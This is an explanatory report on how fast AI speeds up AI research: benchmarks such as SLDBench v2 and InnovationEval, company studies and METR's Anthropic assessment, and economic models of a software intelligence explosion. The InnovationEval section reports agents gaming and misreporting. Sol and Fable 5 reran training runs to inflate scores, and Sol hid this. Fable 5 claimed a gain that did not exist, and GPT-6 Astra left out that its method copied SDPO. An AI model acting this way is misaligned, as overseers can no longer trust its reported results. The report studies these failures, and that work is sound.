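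| Model | R², all results free | R², results bought | Median share of catalogue cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 18% |

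The models were almost equally good at fitting a formula to complete data, but their performance varied widely when they had to buy the data. With purchased data, the share of runs that did no better than predicting the average, or produced no valid score, rose from 11% to 32%. In the 67 runs where the agent bought the whole catalogue, its predictions were about as accurate as with free data, so buying in batches was not itself the problem.

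Agents usually bought cheap, small experiments first and often bought too few large ones. In an image-recognition task, DeepSeek V4 Pro bought 78 results for 4.4% of the catalogue's cost. It worked out the shape of the curve from four cheap groups of models and assumed the rest had the same shape. Its predictions had an R² of −10.8, and 96% of the squared error came from fourteen groups for which it had bought only small-scale results. A few larger experiments in those groups could have tested the assumption.

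Meng and colleagues found the same weakness in simple purchasing rules that used no agent. With a budget of 2% of the catalogue's cost and one fixed type of formula, buying the cheapest results in every group gave a median R² of −1.46, while sampling each group's full price range gave almost exactly 0. The second rule stayed within the same budget by buying fewer experiments, which covered a wider range of sizes.

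The return to experiment compute depends heavily on which experiments are run. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash typically spent the same share of the cost, yet one had more than twice the other's R². The amount spent still mattered, since the models that spent least tended to have the largest rise in failures, with Claude Opus 5.5 the main exception.

Small differences in the table mean little, because R² changed sign between repeats of the same task on 20% to 47% of tasks, depending on the model. The catalogue contained only experiments that people had already run, so the benchmark did not test whether an agent can design a good new one.

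### InnovationEval

Agents in SLDBench v2 search for a known kind of answer, while InnovationEval tests whether they can invent a method. Models had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing baseline for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from a large body of text.

For comparison, Epoch AI used a recent human discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and had to develop ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to give up. The test measured success as the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieved:

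(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Of the two, only Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous assessment, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

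Two newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the study, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its description of its method, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

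The agents therefore had trouble both coming up with the idea and turning a known idea into a working method, which requires correct code, good settings and the judgement to tell a bad idea from a faulty implementation. Fable 5.1 was wrong to stop, and more compute could have helped only if it had kept trying.

These failures are compatible with Sol's success at more routine work. The Decoder reports that Sol autonomously post-trained a smaller model, Luna. That task could be done with existing methods, whereas InnovationEval required a new one.

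### How repeated runs harvest noise

Sol and Fable 5 also raised their reported scores by rerunning nearly identical training runs. Their logs show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its own. Owen and Bye excluded these gains, but had to check the agents' work in detail to find them.

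Two training runs with the same code give different scores because they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 100 runs of a useless method is on average 2.5σ above the method's mean score. The best score so far therefore rises as more compute is used, even though the method never improves. Picking the best of several checkpoints from each run inflates the result further.

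The remedy is to run the winning method again and count only the new scores. If a researcher averages m new runs of the method and m of the baseline, a true gain of δ stands out from the noise by about two standard errors when

m = 8σ²/δ²

Confirming a gain of half a standard deviation requires 32 runs of each method, and confirming a gain of a quarter requires 128. Halving an improvement thus quadruples the compute needed to confirm it. When improvements in a field get smaller, the return to compute falls faster than a curve of unconfirmed results suggests.

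Testing several improvements together can reduce the number of runs needed. If autoresearch's 20 changes contribute equally, their combined effect is 20 times as large as the effect of one change, so confirming it takes one four-hundredth as many runs at the same noise level. But a joint test cannot identify which of the 20 changes were useful.

### What a single invention task can show

InnovationEval covers one kind of method and one hidden paper. A research agent that could match half of all new papers would still have an even chance of failing on any one of them. The comparison is also demanding because the evaluators chose SDPO, a human-developed method, after it had succeeded. Many research groups use thousands of GPU-hours without finding anything as good, and a fair estimate of human returns would include their failures. Some published gains may also be partly luck, since human researchers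 pick their best runs too.

The test used a single budget of 3,000 GPU-hours, so it doesn't show how much another 3,000 would have added. An agent that made no progress may have run out of useful approaches or been close to finding one. Running the same task at several budgets, with new training runs to confirm each result, would distinguish these cases.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they describe progress as exceptionally fast and say recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. They plan to repeat the test, which will require a new hidden paper each time because newer models may have learned the old one in training, as GPT-6 Astra did. Scores could therefore rise over several years because agents improve or because the papers get easier. Retesting older models on each new task would distinguish between the two.

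## The measured pace of progress inside AI companies

Agents that cannot invent a good method alone, like those in InnovationEval, may still speed up the people who can. At AI companies they write code, monitor training runs and analyse results alongside human researchers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published evidence in 2026 on how much this helps. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while Google found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole.

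### From agent activity to better models

Agents write code, which lets researchers run more experiments. Some experiments produce better training methods, which the company uses in its next model. A gain can shrink at every step. Suppose agents let a team write code four times as fast, but the team has enough computing power for only twice as many experiments. It was already running its most promising ones, so the extra experiments raise the number of useful methods by just 30%. Some of these methods fix the same weakness, so the models improve only 20% faster.

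In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. If people skipped the ideas they thought least likely to work, the added experiments will succeed less often than earlier ones. Each added experiment may also have to wait for a training run, however quickly an agent writes the code.

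Models would also improve faster if AI helped researchers choose better experiments, even if nobody wrote more code or ran more tests.

### Spending, tasks and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI published two studies of its own researchers in 2026, both with the main title *Research acceleration*. The first, in September, reported that the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day and that a tenth used more than $7,000. The second, on 18 November, put the median at $2,400 at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If both studies priced AI use in the same way, the median roughly quadrupled between them, but spending is an input and can rise without research improving.

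The September study also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours per human workday, often several at once. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described the figure as "more than three days of research output". It measures running time, so an eight-hour run adds the same amount whether the agent succeeds or fails, and an agent that learns to finish the same job in four hours adds half as much.

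Agents have improved quickly, but people still have to step in often. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. At the October rate, a project that needs five separate two-to-four-hour tasks would finish without help only about 2% of the time, if each task succeeded or failed independently.

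Researchers' choice of which tasks to give agents affects the trend in success rates. The success rate understates the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. The September study's success charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to The Rundown AI. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, leaving out the uncertain tasks would give a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

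In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same study, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The number of experiments is a somewhat more direct measure of progress toward better models. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's researchers also had more computing power by then, so agents cannot account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

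The November study treats lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own capability index as outputs. Only the index measures the models. A team could write twice as much code and run twice as many experiments without finding a better method.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day, on average, in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. A simple economic model gives a rough idea of what this is worth. Let a researcher's output be

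Y = C^a · N^(1−a)

where C is the amount of code, N is all other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, and a is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If that share was half and the other work stayed the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because code is only one part of research, and more of it adds less and less when the rest does not grow.

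The calculation treats every new line as equal to an old one. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of about 1.8. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much working code and 2.1 times the output. If half of that code does something of little value, such as making a chart that nobody would have made by hand, output falls to about 1.5 times its original level.

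Wordier code probably does not explain most of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when code per contributor was 2.5 times its earlier level, and code per contributor more than tripled in the next six months. The model also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding, so the true gain could be higher.

Either way, the result describes the work of one researcher. The company's progress also depends on experiment compute, which more code does not supply.

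### How a capability index works

A capability index measures the capabilities of the models the research produces. A single benchmark is useful for only a few model generations, because later models answer nearly every question correctly. An index links many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models released years apart. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), designed by Epoch AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own versions.

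The usual method gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d, and predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

where k controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Take k = 1 and a model with a capability of 2. The formula predicts that it will score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. Another model that took only the harder test and scored 50% would have a capability of 3. The program can therefore rank it above the first model even if it never took the easier test.

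Under this formula, moving from 98% to 99% on one benchmark raises the index as much as moving from 50% to 67%, so small errors in scores near the maximum cause large errors in the index. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Different assumptions about how hard the hardest questions are can stretch or compress the top of the scale, changing how fast recent progress appears.

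If an index rises 15 points one year and 30 the next, its slope has doubled, but the models have not necessarily become twice as useful, or research twice as productive. The change in slope might not even be permanent. Suppose the index keeps rising at 15 points a year, except for a single jump of 10 points halfway through the second year, perhaps because the company trained a much larger model. A straight line fitted to models spread evenly over that year rises by 30 points, twice the previous year's rise, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump. Only results from later models can show whether progress sped up or the index jumped once.

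The cause of a steeper slope is also not clear from the slope itself. Epoch AI fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the ECI, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause appears to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a new kind of model can steepen the slope even if AI did none of the research behind it.

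A constant slope is equally ambiguous. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of these questions at one company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models, which it did not test itself. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for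 the work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. This judgement draws partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, for which METR calculated the following:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
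|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better shows what the index can establish. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

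Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. The public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out a single jump, and says they raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 to 1.9.

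A jump may still account for part of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph by model family and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data well. Two of the internal models also share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the graph has fewer independent data points than it shows.

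### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the overall pace has doubled, the estimate implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without the added help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

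Much of AI's contribution so far has come from helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Employees gave a far higher estimate in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, a person who does some tasks 12 times faster may spend the rest of the day waiting for results or deciding what to try next.

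Such answers are also often wrong. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Anthropic's staff now have more experience with AI than those developers had, so they may not make the same error, but the trial is a good reason to prefer measurements to opinions. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a review of the company's February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Because of these faults, the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

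METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These predictions make it less likely that the evaluators' expectations biased their findings.

### The redactions and the August risk report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

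These steps connect agent activity to better models. Readers can see that Anthropic's staff use far more AI and that its index has risen faster, but they cannot check whether the greater use caused the faster rise. Access to the full data does not remove all doubt. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

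METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

Anthropic's August risk report had been more cautious. It said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied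 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either the indicator or the index, so a rule that depends on whether the estimate is above or below 2 leaves the company a lot of discretion.

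### Google's finding of no significant acceleration

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reaches a different conclusion about Google's own work. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some components of the research are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

The two findings are compatible because speeding up a small part of a process has little effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel, for example, shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. If agents do a tenth of the work five times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.09. If they do half of the work five times as fast, the factor is 1.67. Rapid automation could therefore leave the overall pace almost unchanged while agents do only small parts of the work, then increase it noticeably as they take over larger parts.

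Google's conclusion also does not directly contradict METR's. Google assessed its own entire research process, while METR estimated how fast another company's models improve on tasks with clear answers and attributed only part of the change to AI.

### Why the companies' results may differ

AI may have sped up research more at Anthropic than at Google. The companies have different models, staff and ways of working, so they need not all benefit at the same time.

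Differences in method could also produce much of the gap. A company's index can date a model from the day staff begin using it or the day the public does. If the company starts to hold models back for longer, a graph of public releases will make its progress look slower than it is. A graph that includes internal models avoids this error, but outsiders cannot retest those models' scores.

The measured acceleration also depends on the pace in the earlier comparison period. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year, which at a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If the earlier pace had been 20 points a year, the same recent progress would give a ratio of only 1.45. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. A company that had progressed faster in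 the earlier period could now be moving as quickly as Anthropic and report no acceleration.

Growth in computing power complicates comparisons of activity more than it complicates METR's comparison of model scores. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments while their supply of compute was rising, so the count alone does not show how much of the increase came from compute. METR checked training compute at Anthropic and ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation for the index. It did not publish a similar breakdown for each stage of model development.

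Each company also influenced what the public could see. OpenAI and Google wrote their own reports, and Anthropic controlled the redactions in METR's. Evidence of rapid acceleration can attract investors and staff, but it can also trigger a company's safety commitments or prompt governments to intervene. Companies could therefore be biased towards overstating or understating acceleration, and the direction could differ between a safety report and an announcement about research tools. METR's conclusion has the advantage that an outside group chose the methods and wrote it, but Anthropic still holds most of the evidence behind it.

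## Whether AI software improves faster than its improvements get harder to find

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, but this doesn't establish whether the pace will keep rising. Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If research capacity grows faster than the difficulty, progress speeds up even on a fixed stock of chips, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion. If the difficulty grows faster, automation brings a burst of progress that gradually slows. Economists compare the two rates with an equation in which the outcome depends on one number, the returns parameter r.

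### The Jones model

Let A be software efficiency, the useful work that a program gets out of each unit of computing power, and let E be research effort. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation of this form in 1995 to describe technology in the whole economy:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort can produce. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work.

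The returns parameter is r = λ/β. Suppose that A and E grow at steady rates g_A and g_E. The left side is then constant, so E^λ · A^(−β) must be constant too, which requires λ · g_E = β · g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

so efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of effort. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so it makes no difference which of them a researcher counts.

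### When AI does all the research

If AI does all the research, effort depends on efficiency. With a fixed amount of computing power c, effort is E = cA, because doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives this threshold and notes that it assumes progress depends only on thinking and requires no experiments.

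Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When λ is 1, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1), or 0.82 for r = 1.4 and 1.35 for r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take:

| Doubling of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 25 | 19 |
| Third | 54 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Fourth | 73 | 30 | 17 | 7 |
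| Fifth | 98 | 30 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 296 | 150 | 105 | 73 |

At r = 1, each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many researchers to do it. At r = 1.4, infinitely many doublings take a total of 167 days, after which the equation gives infinite efficiency. Real software would reach a physical limit first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that r must fall to zero at that limit, though nobody knows how far away it is.

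Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but the gains in the first year depend on the starting pace. At r = 0.7, software in this example still becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months.

### Chips, crops and drugs

The best-known measurements of diminishing returns in research come from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity in several fields by dividing each field's growth rate by the number of researchers working in it, and finds that it fell in almost all of them. For example, doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

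The 2017 working version of the study estimates β for each field on the assumption that λ is 1, so r is simply 1/β:

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
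| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | – | – |

The ranges for crops come from two versions of the calculation. For cotton, one version gives a β of 2.5 and the other gives −0.9. The negative value would mean that improvements became easier to find. The published study puts β for the whole economy at 3.1, or an r of 0.32. Bloom and colleagues give no β for drugs because they measure output as the number of new drugs rather than as a growth rate. Research productivity in drugs halved about every 20 years, a slower fall than in Eroom's Law, which covers a period that starts earlier and measures research in dollars instead of researchers.

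Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet chips have by far the highest r. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so each 1% of progress made further progress only 0.2% harder, compared with more than 3% harder in the whole economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly only because companies hired researchers so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest they did so because better chips are useful in almost every industry.

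Fields differ partly because some have much more room to improve. Transistors could shrink enough for density to double more than 20 times in four decades. The corn figures imply that yields grew by about 1.4% a year, too slowly to double in four decades. A plant can use only the light, water and soil available to it.

The choice of measure also affects r. Chip density is proportional to the square of how finely a factory can draw lines, so if Bloom and colleagues had measured line width, r for chips would have been 2.5 instead of 5. Replacing A with A^k multiplies r by k. A high r for chips and a low one for corn therefore do not prove that chip research is 20 or 30 times as fruitful as corn research. The threshold of 1 is special only when A is the number of researchers the software can run on a given set of chips.

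Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, raise a more basic doubt about the figure for the whole economy. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Their estimate of r was similar, at about 0.25, but they could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. Anyone who already believes that research drives growth can still use the estimate, but the data alone are weak evidence for that belief.

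### Estimates for AI software

Erdil and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, also estimated r for five kinds of software. Only two of them, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), are branches of machine learning. The others include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

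| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Central r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | about 1.5 years | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The chess estimate uses much better data than the others. Stockfish is an open-source program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform and publish the results. Erdil and colleagues took 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 and converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day. Progress was faster when developers ran more tests, and the relation was statistically significant (p = 0.004).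 But developers may also run more tests when a line of research looks promising, so the extra tests may not have caused all of the faster progress.

The simpler method of dividing Stockfish's annual efficiency growth (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%) gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate. That ratio equals r only once both are growing steadily, so this method can easily put a field's r above 1 when it is actually below 1, or the reverse.

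The separate estimates of λ (0.39) and β (0.48) also imply that a slowdown can be mild. If chess software did its own research with these values, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before, and the tenth would take about 1.7 times as long as the first.

For each of the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate, and they measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They began with a range of possible values for r from 0.03 to 37 and narrowed it with that one observation. The SAT estimate is the only one whose range is entirely above 1, but it depends on a weak measurement. Erdil and colleagues took a study of SAT solvers, which concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

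Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight, although it is the only one below 1. It also warns that two of the others measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The vision estimate is based on the computation needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate on the amount of experience a model needs, but the threshold applies to the computation needed to run a trained model.

Forethought starts from the same numbers but reaches higher estimates. It estimates that the efficiency of language models, which it considers the most relevant case, doubles about every six months. It takes the vision estimate of 1.4 as a guide, then raises it for two reasons. Techniques applied after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, multiply the gains from training and could contribute as much as a factor of two. New abilities, which aren't included in efficiency figures, could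 plausibly contribute another factor of two. Forethought's best guess for recent years is roughly 1 to 4.

Forethought also compares improvement in algorithms generally with growth in the programming workforce. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the workforce grew by about 7%, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises great caution about this figure. The same simple ratio overstated returns in chess by a factor of three, and correcting a similar error here would reduce r to about 1.3.

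Recent progress also took place while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly, so Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a future with fixed chips. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 29% less time. Most of the range's width comes from judgements that no data set has yet tested.

### Poor measures of effort and progress

Counting papers or authors in one field misses ideas that come from elsewhere. Modern language models, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network and first became popular in image recognition. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light for the same reason. Generators, fluorescent tubes and LEDs had all contributed to it, so it was unclear which research to count.

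A narrow measure of research effort can also grow much faster than a broad one, especially in a young field. Suppose that in one year software efficiency triples, the number of people publishing on the subject grows by half, and the staff and computing power of the leading companies triple. Then r is 2.7 if effort is measured by the number of people publishing, and 1 if it is measured by the companies' resources. Both measures are defensible. The companies do most of the work on the largest models, but they also use ideas from universities, whose resources have grown more slowly. Including the universities would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

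Measures of progress are no better. Most give one average rate over several years, so an analyst has to assume that the pace was constant. Epoch AI's tests for acceleration suggest that reasoning models may have increased it since 2024. Efficiency also measures only how little compute a system needs to do something that an earlier one could already do. Two copies of a weak model may contribute far less to research than one copy of a better model, and there is no agreed way to convert intelligence into a number of researchers. Efficiency figures understate r if intelligence has a large effect on research, but overstate it if A should measure intelligence itself, which has probably grown more slowly than efficiency.

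The equation may also fail when research effort grows very fast. It came from work on economies in which the number of researchers rises by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply that number by thousands within a few years. If a field whose efficiency doubles every six months had a million times as many researchers, the next doubling would take 16 seconds with λ = 1, or about 20 hours with the λ of 0.39 from chess. Many single training runs take longer than that, and some discoveries have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The Jones model has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it is least reliable just after full automation.

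### Progress that depends on scale

Some discoveries save more computation on large problems than on small ones. For example, reducing the work of matrix multiplication from n³ to n^(9/4) steps would save a factor of n^0.75, ignoring fixed overhead. That is about 180-fold for a matrix with 1,000 rows and about 5,600-fold for one with 100,000. If the largest matrix in use grew from the first size to the second, an analyst who measured efficiency on it each year would record a further 32-fold improvement without any new discovery.

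If AI software has improved in this way, part of its measured progress came from larger computers rather than research. If half of the growth in vision efficiency did, the estimate of r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.7, and the acceleration in the earlier example would become a slowdown. Some of this progress would continue on fixed hardware, because more efficient software can handle larger problems, but it would be slower.

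Growth in computing power may also have made new ideas easier to find. Forethought suggests that researchers have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, where nobody had worked before. If computing power stopped growing, there would be fewer new scales to explore, and returns could diminish faster than they have in the past. Epoch AI raises a similar concern, because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and better hardware may have let researchers test more complex ideas.

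An advantage can also shrink with scale. The savings from the optimisers Muon and Soap shrank in Wen and colleagues' tests, but not in Qiu and colleagues' tests. An improvement found on small models can therefore be larger, smaller or the same on large ones, and an average efficiency figure does not show this variation.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

More analysis of past trends is unlikely to resolve these doubts, because the number of researchers, computing power and software efficiency all grew together. Controlled experiments could separate their effects.

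A simple experiment would measure how much of software progress comes from better data. A laboratory would train models with an old method and a new one, each on both an old and a new collection of text. If most of the gain came from the new text, better algorithms would deserve less credit, and an acceleration driven only by algorithms would be less likely. Past studies have relied on published results, in which methods and data usually changed at the same time.

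Another experiment would randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare how much each group improves the software. This is the most direct way to learn how much progress depends on computing power rather than labour. Random assignment would avoid the bias that arises because companies normally give the largest budgets to their most promising projects, which makes computing power look more productive than it is.

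Scaling experiments would test whether methods found on small models still help on large ones. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from small runs about a method they have already chosen. Choosing between methods is harder, because their ranking can change, as it did in the optimiser tests.

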